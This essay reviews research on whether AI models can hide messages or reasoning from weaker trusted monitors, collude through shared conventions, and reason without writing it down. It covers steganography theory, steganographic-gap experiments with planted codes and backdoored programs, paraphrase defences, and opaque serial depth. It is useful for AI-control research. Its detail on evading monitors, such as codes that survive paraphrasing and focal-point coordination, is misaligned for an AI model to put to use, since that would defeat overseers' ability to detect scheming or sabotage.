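# Early arrival of steganography, obfuscation and collusion skills in AI models

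## The question and the terms it needs

Trusted monitoring is a way of supervising one AI model with another. A developer has a strong model that can do difficult work, but cannot rule out that this model is scheming, meaning that it is pretending to cooperate while pursuing another aim. The developer also has an older or smaller model that it considers unlikely to scheme. The weaker model reads what the stronger one writes and flags anything that looks wrong. Researchers call the weaker model the trusted model and the stronger one the untrusted model.

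The trusted model is less capable than the untrusted model it watches, and the size of that gap matters a good deal. Developers judge it partly by general benchmarks, which are collections of test problems on which any model can be scored. The nominal gap is the difference between the two models' benchmark scores. Most of what benchmarks test, such as organic chemistry, has little bearing on whether one model can fool another. The effective gap is the difference, on a common scale, between the untrusted model's skill at evading detection and the trusted model's skill at detecting evasion. It may be much wider than the nominal gap if skill at evading develops ahead of general ability.

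OpenAI says in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the safety document published with the model) that the model is better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests, although the two performed similarly on most tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The blogger thezvi quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and thinks that monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage, at least for now.

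### What a monitor reads and what it can miss

Language models do much of their harder work in writing. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought. A monitor is a model or person that reads another model's output or reasoning to detect misbehaviour. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes monitors that only read the messages passing between models from those that can also inspect each model's internal state. It also distinguishes passive monitors, which only read, from active ones, which can insert their own messages. A trusted model that only reads text has the least information to work with.

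A model could get past such a reader in several ways. Steganography is hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that an observer does not notice it. For example, a postcard about the weather at the seaside could, by earlier arrangement, tell the recipient to sell the house. Encoded reasoning is reasoning written out in text whose real content a reader cannot see. It is steganographic if the text looks innocent and ciphered if the text is openly unreadable. A shopkeeper who does his sums in a private shorthand is using a cipher, but he would be using steganography if he could do them in what looked like a letter to his aunt.

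Hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text is much harder than hiding a message the writer already knows, because the writer has to work out each step while finding innocent words to carry it. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) builds a set of tests around this difference. It treats the ability to hide a known message as a precondition for hiding reasoning, on the grounds that a model that cannot hide a sequence of digits it has been given cannot hide one it must first compute.

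Unverbalised reasoning is computation inside the network that never appears in the text, as when a person asked to multiply six by seven answers forty-two without showing any working. Even a more skilled reader can't find it in the text, although a monitor can still examine what the model goes on to do.

Sometimes the monitor has to check software. A subtle backdoor is a flaw deliberately hidden in code that otherwise works and looks normal, much as a locksmith might fit a good front-door lock that also opens with a key he keeps for himself. This creates a new difficulty for the monitor, which has to distinguish sabotage from the mistakes that honest programmers often make.

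Collusion is when two or more AI instances (single running copies of a model) cooperate against the wishes of the people who run them. Two night watchmen who are supposed to check on each other are colluding if they both sleep and both sign the log, even if they never discussed it. A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that parties who cannot communicate pick because each expects the others to pick it. For example, if two friends lose each other in a railway station and their phones are dead, they both go to the big clock.

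Focal points matter for hidden messages too. According to Motwani and colleagues, a hidden channel needs an agreed set of possible messages, a way to encode them in text and a way to decode them, and the sender and receiver must agree on all three without discussing them openly, because the monitor would read the discussion. Their shared knowledge may already single out one scheme, but if it doesn't, a focal point might.

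### What the general yardsticks measure

In practice, general capability means a score on one of a few broad measures. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. It combines many benchmarks into a single number, much like an IQ score. For each benchmark, a fitted S-shaped curve relates a model's index value to its expected score. A statistical model infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of AI models that took overlapping sets of tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI scaled them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, so a developer using the first to monitor the second would face a nominal gap of 20 points. On Globaia's chart of these scores, the highest value in November 2026 is 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Earlier values can shift by a few points whenever Epoch AI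 refits the index.

The other common measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. METR (2026) estimates that this horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. That figure comes from a revised set of tasks, and the revision alone raised the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%.

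The ECI and the time horizon give slightly different rates of progress in general capability. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. When the index was new, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship still held, the time horizon would now be doubling about every 130 days, but the relationship may have changed. Anyone who claims that a skill is growing faster than general capability needs to say which measure they mean.

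A single score also hides large differences between domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has an overall ECI of 166, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Someone who used the overall score to choose the better of the two at writing code would pick the wrong one. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI and still be very capable in its domain. It calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity but not for concealment, so only other people's experiments can show how concealment skill compares with the index.

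METR's unit can also measure a narrow skill. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to GPT-6 Astra's unverbalised reasoning and estimates that the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team's earlier median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. That forecast was much too low, but this doesn't show that unverbalised reasoning has improved faster than general capability, which may also have beaten its forecasts over the same months. The estimate is loose because the model scored so close to full marks on the team's tasks.

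A model with general superhumanity would do better on practically any intellectual task than people who are good at that task. No ECI value marks this point, because the scale has no maximum and its values are meaningful only in comparison with other models. A model can also lead the index without being generally superhuman. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models, including the index's two leaders, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, whom thezvi cites in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, is more impressed. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human ability across the board) or "jagged" AGI, which is strong in some areas and weak in others. Even by his description, the model falls short of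 general superhumanity, so the period the hypothesis covers has not ended.

### Three claims that go by one name

The idea that evasion skills arrive early can mean at least three things, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

- (a) An evasion skill becomes useful against a weaker monitor before the model is superhuman overall. This is early arrival in the strict sense.
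- (b) Evasion skill rises faster than the general index.
- (c) Evasion skill rises faster than detection skill.

Claim (a) can be true while (b) and (c) are both false. Suppose one scale could measure general capability, hiding and detecting, with general superhumanity at 200 (all numbers here are invented). Today's untrusted model scores 160 on general capability and 150 on hiding, and the trusted model that monitors it scores 140 on detecting. General capability and detecting each gain 14 points a year, while hiding gains 10. Hiding improves the most slowly of the three, so (b) and (c) are false. Yet the untrusted model can already hide things from its monitor, and it keeps that advantage for two and a half years, until hiding and detecting are both at 175 and general capability is at 195. A developer who knew only that hiding was improving most slowly would have felt safe throughout that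 period.

The reverse can also happen. Hiding might gain on detection every year, as in (c), but start so far behind that it is still behind when general superhumanity arrives. And (b) alone implies nothing about monitoring, because detection may be improving faster than the index by just as much.

The claims also need different evidence. One careful test of one model against one monitor can support (a). Claim (b) requires the same test on many models of different ages, and (c) requires a matching series for the monitors. Such series are much scarcer than single tests. Motwani and colleagues make the boldest early claim in the direction of (c). They report that steganographic ability rises with general capability and outpaces overseers of equal capability, which are harder to evade than weaker trusted models. But the paper dates from 2024, its standout model was GPT-4, and it describes the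 abilities of models at that time as limited.

Whether (a) holds also depends a good deal on what counts as "useful". Karpov found that several recent models could hide short runs of digits from a monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read only the finished text and the question it was supposed to answer. None of the five models in the reasoning tests could hide its reasoning in a way that reliably helped it solve a problem. A few digits would be enough for a prearranged signal between two copies, but too few for planning anything complicated. Whether (a) holds for these models therefore depends on what a model would need to hide, and the answer can differ from one evasion skill to the next.

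### Whether a model can and whether it would

Nearly all the tests in this field tell a model to hide something and then check whether it succeeded. They measure ability, which is poor evidence of inclination, meaning whether a model would hide anything unasked. In Karpov's tests, the model receives an innocent question, a secret task and the method of concealment. This measures only part of the ability, since a model acting on its own would have to devise a method and find a reader who could follow it.

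The scores also mix ability with inclination. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the preliminary exercise and returned empty answers, so it was left out of the reasoning tests. Models of the GPT-5 series were worse at hiding digits than the older GPT-4.1, but they also refused more often. In 6 of 644 trials, GPT-5.2 declined the instruction and then produced text that partly followed it. Such refusals make claim (b) harder to test, because hiding skill seems to fall when scores are plotted by release date, even though part of the change is in how often the models refused. A model's refusal to hide a message for a stranger is also weak evidence about whether it would hide one for its own reasons, as a scheming model would.

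Another difficulty with direct tests of inclination is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. OpenAI's card, as quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Behaviour that no tester requested is better evidence of inclination, and much rarer. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face, therefore counts for more than a single case normally would.

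Another argument is that inclination could grow out of ordinary training. Motwani and colleagues write an agent's objective as *J* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is its main goal, such as the profit on a portfolio, and *h* stands for side conditions, such as not committing fraud. Suppose that collusion raises *g* whether or not it is secret, and that the penalty in *h* falls only on agents whose collusion is discovered. Secret collusion then yields a higher *J* than ordinary behaviour, because *g* is larger and *h* is the same. The paper also ranks ordinary behaviour above open collusion, which requires the further assumption that the penalty exceeds the gain, but the result about secrecy holds without it. Training that rewards *J* could therefore lead to secret collusion even in an agent with no wish to deceive, though only experiments can show how often real training would find such a strategy.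 The argument also makes inclination depend on ability, since only agents that can keep their collusion secret avoid the penalty.

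## Theory of hidden messages, and the arguments for early or late arrival

The standard example in the theory of steganography, which Simmons published in 1984, concerns two prisoners who want to plan an escape by letter. A warden reads everything they write and will punish them if a letter looks odd, so they must hide the plan in letters that seem ordinary. A trusted model that reads a stronger model's output is in much the same position as the warden. The theory establishes the exact conditions under which the warden must fail, but it is a poor guide to how soon language models will be skilled enough to get hidden messages past him.

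### When the warden cannot tell

Cachin gave the first information-theoretic definition of security for such letters in 1998, according to Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*. The definition compares two probability distributions. *C* gives each possible letter the probability that a prisoner with nothing to hide would write it. *S* does the same for a prisoner who is hiding a message. Cachin measured how far apart they are by relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

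D(*C*‖*S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂ [*C*(*x*) / *S*(*x*)]

The sum runs over all possible letters *x*. A scheme is secure to within ε if the divergence is at most ε. If it is zero, the two distributions are identical and the scheme is perfectly secure, so the warden can only guess, however clever he is and however many letters he reads.

Suppose an honest prisoner closes seven letters in ten with "regards" and three in ten with "best wishes". A plotter uses the two closings to mean yes and no, and uses them equally often. The divergence is about 0.12 bits per letter, which is very little evidence, but it accumulates over many letters. Fifty honest letters would give the warden about 6 bits, or odds of roughly 60 to 1 that the writer was honest, and a plotter's letters would provide evidence against him at about the same rate. A plotter who kept to the honest proportions would leave no such evidence,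 but he could send at most 0.88 bits per letter instead of 1.

*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives the general result that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling pairs hidden messages with innocent texts at random, without changing how often either occurs. The coupling with the lowest entropy, or least randomness in the pairing as a whole, carries the most information.

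All this assumes that somebody knows *C*. Nobody knows it for ordinary human writing, because that would require assigning an exact probability to every text a person might write. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, call the assumption unrealistic and point out that Cachin acknowledged the problem when he presented his model.

Language models changed the situation because they assign an explicit probability to each possible next word. *Distribution-Preserving Steganography Based on Text-to-Speech Generative Models* (2018) already noted this property in models that generate their output piece by piece. If "innocent text" is defined as what a particular language model would have written, *C* is known exactly, which makes it possible to prove things about it. Yan and colleagues compare six provably secure schemes of this kind. The two from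 2021 slightly alter the model's distribution, while the four published since 2023 leave it unchanged.

These schemes still have practical faults. The earliest of the four sometimes garbles the message, and *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes it as too slow for practical use with a language model's full vocabulary. According to Yan and colleagues, no scheme yet leaves the distribution unchanged, recovers the message perfectly and needs little computation. The proofs also hold only relative to the chosen model, so text that passes perfectly as the output of a small language model may still look very strange in a prisoner's letter.

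*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse, circular problem for monitors that read a model's chain of thought. To build the distribution of innocent reasoning, a developer would already need to know which samples hide something. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute, because normal reasoning varies a good deal between models and training methods. The developer also can't use the suspect model's own usual output. If training has taught that model to hide things habitually, its usual output includes the hiding, so the measured divergence is zero.

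The remaining option is to check whether the text looks suspicious, but a well-hidden message would not look odd. OpenAI's o3 sometimes did reason in oddly chosen words, and nobody could tell whether these were a code or a harmless by-product of training.

### Measuring hidden content by its usefulness

Anwar and colleagues instead look at how a hidden message affects what its reader can do. Prisoners who hide an escape plan in a letter intend to use it, so a warden who can't read the plan may still notice that the recipient has become better at finding unlocked doors. Hidden content generally makes a text more useful to a reader who can decode it than to one who can't, and the steganographic gap is that difference in usefulness.

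The definition needs two readers. The Receiver can decode whatever is in the text. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task, once with the text and once without it. Let *U* be the best average score that a reader can achieve, on whatever scale the auditor chooses, and let *I* be the improvement that the text brings:

*I* = *U*(with the text) − *U*(without the text)

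The steganographic gap is the Receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = *I*(Receiver) − *I*(Sentinel)

Dividing Δ by the Receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1. When the gap is positive, it is the share of the text's useful content that the Receiver can use but the Sentinel can't.

Suppose the Receiver answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without the text and 90 with it, while the Sentinel goes from 40 to 50. The improvements are 50 and 10, so the gap is 40 points and the normalised gap is 0.8. Now suppose the text hides nothing and the Receiver's scores are the same, but a weaker Sentinel goes from only 20 to 50 because it reads poorly. It improves by 30, so the normalised gap is 0.4. A third Sentinel that also scores 20 without the text but reads well might reach 80 with it. The gap is then negative, because this model had more to learn from the text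 than the Receiver did.

The second of those Sentinels poses a problem for trusted monitoring. A developer with a trusted model as capable as the untrusted one would have little need for the untrusted one, so in practice the Sentinel will often be weaker. The gap will then reflect both concealment and the Sentinel's failure to understand. Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement with Sentinels of different ability. A gap that persists with the most capable Sentinel is better evidence of concealment.

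To validate the measure, the team mostly planted hidden content of known strength and checked whether the gap increased with that strength. In the simplest experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote out its reasoning on mathematics, general knowledge and coin-flip problems. The Sentinel received the same reasoning with a varying share of the words in cipher. When the Sentinel was a copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them. A 3-billion-parameter Sentinel produced negative gaps when only a few words were in cipher.

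A second experiment used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to teach models to track coin flips in codewords. One model learned two codewords, another learned four, and a third learned none. The gap was about zero when the same model was both Receiver and Sentinel. With the four-codeword model as Receiver, the gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel had learned no codewords and 0.29 when it had learned two.

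The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in cipher. The model had to write programs containing a backdoor triggered by a secret input, and the readers had to recover that input from the model's reasoning. The model's advantage over every Sentinel grew with the number of training examples.

The gap also stayed at or below zero, as it should, when anyone could read the code. A smaller Qwen model learned to write loan summaries in a gloomy tone for one nationality and a cheerful tone for another. The original model, without this training, predicted the loan decision from those summaries as accurately as the trained one, at 88%.

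A last set of tests compared the gap with paraphrasing, a common defence in which another model rewrites the text to try to scramble any code. The team planted six codes in loan summaries, two in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning. The Receiver scored 100% on all six, and the Sentinel scored 27 to 52 points lower. A mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the codes. A harsher one weakened all four in the formatting and wording, barely weakened the two in the meaning, and damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. Motwani and colleagues had predicted that codes in the meaning would be hard to remove, with a proof that even ideal paraphrasing leaves room for a message in the choice of what to say.

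These are good results for a measuring instrument, but in every case the researchers had arranged the hiding or trained for it. The gap has not yet been used to detect a model that started hiding messages by itself. It also covers only the task the auditor thought to test, and only effects that appear during the audit. A model that recognised the audit might deliberately perform badly. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that such a model would have to guess how capable the Sentinel was, because the auditor can keep that secret.

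### What a program can hide and what a model can

Norelli and Bronstein's program hides one readable text inside another of the same length. It uses an open language model with 8 billion parameters and takes seconds on a laptop. They tested it on three Reddit posts, producing 100 fake texts for each, and a language model scored all the fakes about as plausible as genuine posts. However, the fakes were generally less probable than the posts hidden inside them, so a reader with both texts and a language model could usually pick the original. When the hidden text was a string of random characters, which no model can predict, the fake was gibberish.

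Hiding a message with a small model on a laptop does not show that a frontier model could hide one unaided, because the small model only supplies probabilities. A separate program does the hiding with exact arithmetic, and the sender and receiver both run it with the same secret key. A model that hides a message in its own writing has no such program. It has to choose the right words as it generates text, and if it works them out in written reasoning first, the monitor can read that reasoning.

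Motwani and colleagues say that to carry out perfectly secure steganography unaided, a model would need to simulate its own word probabilities, store long random keys and compute couplings. In toy settings, GPT-4 could sometimes write out its probabilities for whole sentences. It produced valid couplings for up to about ten options, and the most efficient kind for only two. By comparison, Norelli and Bronstein put a typical language model's vocabulary at about 100,000 fragments of text. Newer models should do better, but doing these calculations silently, for every word, while writing is much harder.

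The date of a mathematical scheme is therefore almost no guide to when a model acquires the skill. The perfectly secure schemes of 2023 depended on advances in mathematics and engineering, and would have worked just as well if language models had stopped improving that year.

Tools make this distinction less clear. GPT-4 couldn't perform standard encryption on its own, but it could with a code interpreter, which also let it compute couplings. An agent that can run programs might use them for all of this computation, so Motwani and colleagues suggest restricting access to outside tools. However, a monitor can inspect the programs the agent runs.

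The theory matters more for the limits it sets on monitoring. No statistical test of the text alone can detect a perfectly secure scheme, so a better monitor of the text would not help if a model ever became able to use one. But a model may never need perfect security, because it only has to get past the monitor it actually faces. The simplest kind of steganography, making small changes to an existing text, requires none of the special abilities listed by Motwani and colleagues.

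### Reasons to expect early arrival

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. They were trained on the same texts and tend to make the same choices, so they may arrive at the same code without communicating. In tests by Motwani and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4 chose the same simple scheme about 56% of the time, but the same complex scheme only about 16% of the time. A model that hides its own reasoning has an even easier task, since it is both writer and reader.

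This argument assumes that the copies know the convention and the monitor does not. But the trusted model is often an older version from the same family as the untrusted one, and related models share conventions too. In the cipher experiment by Anwar and colleagues, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 read the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's output better than Sentinels based on the more capable GPT-5 did. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models of the same family may reason in similar ways, though GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the difference. The loan experiment fits the first explanation, since the untrained model could easily read the trained model's tone. But the trained model was still at an early stage of training. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues that inspired the loan experiment, the model began with a similarly open code and moved to a private one after much more training. Shared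 weights therefore make early arrival likely only where something has changed the copies' conventions so much that related models can't follow them.

A second argument for early arrival is that hiding is a narrow task. A model does not need to be able to run a company for a month to pass on one prearranged signal. Anwar and colleagues observe that a single hidden bit can create a large gap if a decision depends on it. Machines have often mastered narrow tasks, such as chess, long before broad ones.

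Programmers, however, built chess programs to win at chess. A narrow skill that nobody trains develops as a by-product of general ability, at roughly the same pace. Motwani and colleagues found this pattern in the models of 2024, whose scores for ciphers, couplings and agreement on codes were highly correlated with their benchmark scores. Their result is evidence against the idea that hiding skills develop faster than general ability. These skills could still arrive early in the strict sense if a low level is enough to be useful, as is probably the case for a yes-or-no signal.

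Models may not have to invent their methods either. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) argues that a model in wide use will probably come across detailed descriptions of encoding methods, including research papers. A developer who relies on a monitor should then assume that the model can get past it if any prompt would enable the model to do so. I think this is the right standard for a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it sets a low bar for deciding that the skill has arrived. A model can follow a good description of an encoding method well before it can devise one, and the receiver still needs the same description.

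The argument most specific to trusted monitoring is that the monitor is weak. In group tests by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 instances coordinated undetected by an overseer about 26% of the time, and a weaker overseer should miss more.

Whether a weaker monitor misses hidden messages depends on whether catching a message takes the same sort of ability as hiding one. Anwar and colleagues' experiments suggest that it often doesn't. When they gave two Sentinels, with 14 billion and 3 billion parameters, more time to reason about a text in codewords, the gap shrank and the Sentinels worked out the codebook more often. Familiarity also helped, as the GPT-4.1 Sentinels beat better models. A monitor's general weakness is decisive only where the code is too subtle for any amount of rereading, or where it depends on a secret the monitor cannot learn.

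### Reasons to expect late arrival

Schulz also presents much of the opposing case, explaining why a model's reasoning may stay readable. Developers first train language models on human text, and the models imitate how people reason in it. Later training usually penalises a model for straying far from its earlier behaviour. The model must also produce answers that people can understand, which makes a second, private language hard to maintain.

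This explains well why models write plainly by default. It is much weaker evidence about what they are capable of, since human text is also full of codes, hints and double meanings. The penalty for straying is usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's new output and its old output, the same kind of quantity that Cachin's steganographer tries to reduce to zero. This penalty is large for a cipher but may be almost zero for a hidden meaning carried by normal-looking text, and Schulz accepts that it could therefore make steganography more likely.

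He also reports that, as of October 2025, no one had shown current models encoding their reasoning to a significant degree without being specifically instructed or trained to do so. This supports the claim that ordinary training gives little reward for hiding reasoning. The evidence is good for ciphers but weaker for steganography, which by definition a reader would not notice. The argument also depends on the rewards staying small, and Schulz lists several pressures that could increase them, including training against monitors and penalties for long reasoning.

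I think the strongest argument for late arrival is that a model has to solve a problem and disguise the solution in the same words, which none of the models in Karpov's reasoning tests could do reliably. Given this extra difficulty, Schulz expects a model that sets out to hide its thoughts to begin with linguistic drift, in which its wording becomes a private dialect, because drift doesn't require the text to look normal. Steganography would come later, so developers would have a visible warning first.

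The double-load argument depends on the model having to do its thinking in the text. If the model can do a calculation without writing it down, it only has to hide the result, which is easier. So the argument weakens as unverbalised reasoning improves. How much reasoning a model can do this way depends partly on its opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation steps it can run without passing through readable text.

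Schulz notes an exception to his forecast. A model might become aware of its situation only after it had learned steganography, and then it would have no reason to pass through the visible stage. I would add that a model aware enough to want to hide might also realize that a sudden private dialect would attract attention, and wait. The forecast is therefore most reliable for drift that nobody intends.

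Schulz expects alien reasoning, an idea he takes from Paul Christiano, to arrive last. The model thinks in concepts that people don't have, so they can't follow its chain of thought even though it hides nothing and uses familiar words, much as a layperson can't follow a proof in abstract mathematics. He thinks this problem will probably appear only at very high capability, when reasoning that humans can understand has become a bottleneck.

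That seems plausible if the reader is a human expert. But a trusted model may be closer to a layperson, and Schulz allows that people might understand reasoning that trusted models can't. Reasoning could then become alien to an automated monitor long before it became alien to specialists, who couldn't take over the monitoring because there is far too much model output for them to read.

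## How much a model can reason without writing it down

A monitor that reads a chain of thought can only catch reasoning that the model writes there. Most current language models have to write out long reasoning because of their design. They are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each doing arithmetic on the results from below. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs through the whole stack for each one. While processing a new token, a layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. But results from near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only through the token the model has just written, which becomes part of the input for the next run.

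Within a single forward pass, information in a transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can do many calculations in parallel at each layer, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence. A calculation with more dependent steps than that can continue only if the model writes an intermediate result in its output, where a person could read it.

The limit on how much a model can reason without writing it down also limits what it can conceal, because much serious misbehaviour seems to need long chains of dependent steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: secretly running a model inside its developer's own systems, and behaving well in training in order to gain power later. A model planning either would probably have to develop and revise a strategy, and if it can't do all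 of that silently, it has to write some of it down.

The limit on unverbalised reasoning does not prevent misbehaviour that takes little thought. It also does not guarantee that a monitor can understand what the model writes, since the text may contain encoded reasoning.

### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on the limit. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, could have counted layers, but people disagree about what counts as a layer. They borrowed a measure from complexity theory instead. A circuit breaks a calculation down into simple operations called gates. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to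 an output. Many circuits can do the same calculation, so the definition takes the shallowest:

Depth(*f*) = min over *C* of [ max over *P* of Length(*P*) ]

Here *f* is the function the network computes, *C* is any circuit of reasonable size that computes *f*, and *P* is any path through *C*. "Reasonable" means that the number of gates is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without this limit, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

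The next step is to mark the points in the calculation that a person could interpret, such as the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between marked points. A standard transformer that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does a very long calculation, but its opaque serial depth is only the depth of one pass through its layers.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For a small model, this bound is simple enough to work out by hand. Gemma 3 1B is an open Google model with about a billion parameters and 26 layers. Most of its circuit depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. Adding in pairs halves the list each round, so 8 numbers take 3 rounds. The model represents each token by 1,152 numbers, which take 11 rounds to add. The steps are as follows.

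1. Looking up a token in a vocabulary of 262,144 entries takes 18 steps, and rescaling the result takes 1.
2. Each layer normalises its numbers four times, to keep them in a sensible range. Each normalisation takes 17 steps, 11 for the addition and 6 for the remaining arithmetic, which makes 68.
3. Each layer also gathers information from earlier tokens, a process called attention. In 22 layers it covers only the last 512 tokens and takes 71 steps. In the other 4 it covers the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and takes 83 because the sums are longer.
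4. The rest of each layer takes 30 steps. The total is therefore 169 steps for each of the 22 layers and 181 for each of the 4.
5. A last normalisation takes 17 steps, and scoring the possible next tokens takes 12.

The bound is 19 + (22 × 169) + (4 × 181) + 17 + 12 = 4,490 steps. The same method gives these bounds for the whole family, each at the longest text the model accepts:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
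|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Text length matters even less, since doubling it adds just 20 steps to the largest model's bound.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates such bounds in seconds, though its figures are about 28% higher than those they calculated by hand. They used it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The model had 91 billion parameters, of which each token used 11 billion. The program's bounds were 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary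 ones.

This is weak evidence, because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and Gemma had 48. At Gemma's rate per layer, 28 layers would come to about 6,600 steps, so the number of layers explains roughly two-thirds of the difference. In later figures for the Gemma 4 family, the mixture-of-experts model has the higher bound. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of 21,235 for the family's 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a conventional model with 31 billion parameters. These are all upper bounds, so the true depths could be in either order.

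### What counts as readable

Every one of these figures depends on which points in the calculation count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to whoever uses the measure. They suggest checking whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those points, or considering what training has optimised them to do. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turn the second suggestion into a fixed rule. A point in the calculation counts as a readable bottleneck only if it meets three conditions:

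- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, through its initial training on such material. Code and images count as well as prose.
- The model can output only tokens that took their meaning from that training. This excludes newly invented symbols and raw lists of internal numbers.
- Nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, such as a coded copy of its own internal state.

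Developers also need to avoid training the model by passing corrections backwards through the tokens, because that would shape the tokens to suit the next stage of the calculation, whether or not a person could read them.

Ordinary later training doesn't change the resulting figure, which Sheffield and colleagues call NLS depth. The depth stays the same when developers prompt the model, train it on another model's output, penalise long reasoning or reward correct answers, even if the chain of thought turns into gibberish. A developer can therefore work out the depth from a design before spending anything on training. But although the measure is connected with readability, a model that reasons in a private dialect has the same NLS depth as one that reasons in plain English.

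The new version also allows more powerful gates, which can each apply any function to a pair of 32-bit numbers. These gates and some careful rearrangement lower the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954 without any change to the model, so a single depth figure means little by itself. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated the same way.

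For a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* numbers per token and a text of *S* tokens, they give this approximation, with both logarithms rounded up:

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Doubling *L* doubles the depth, while doubling *d* or *S* barely changes it, so NLS depth closely tracks the number of layers in the open models Sheffield and colleagues examined. None of those that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. Kimi-K3 is unusually deep for its number of layers because it handles earlier text differently, which the researchers find somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep because it repeats a trivial normalisation of 16 numbers that involves nothing the model has learned. The researchers accept that counting those steps is a flaw in their definition.

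Depth has also grown slowly. In open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model has to be sixteen times larger to be twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers divide it between size and data as they have in the past, depth will double every three to four years. METR's time horizon has been doubling in about three months. Steps of computation and minutes of human work are very different units, but the contrast suggests that most of the recent progress in general capability has not come from greater depth. As long as developers keep this design, the capacity for unverbalised reasoning should grow gradually.

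### How it could jump

A model can do more reasoning in sequence without writing it down if results can return to the bottom of the stack without passing through text. A looped transformer does this by running through some or all of its layers several times before it writes a token. Repeating the whole stack *k* times multiplies its opaque serial depth by *k*. Looping does not by itself make a model unusually deep, since two passes through 60 layers are no deeper than one pass through 120. But even doubling the depth would equal years of growth at the usual rate, and some designs let the number of passes vary while the model is running.

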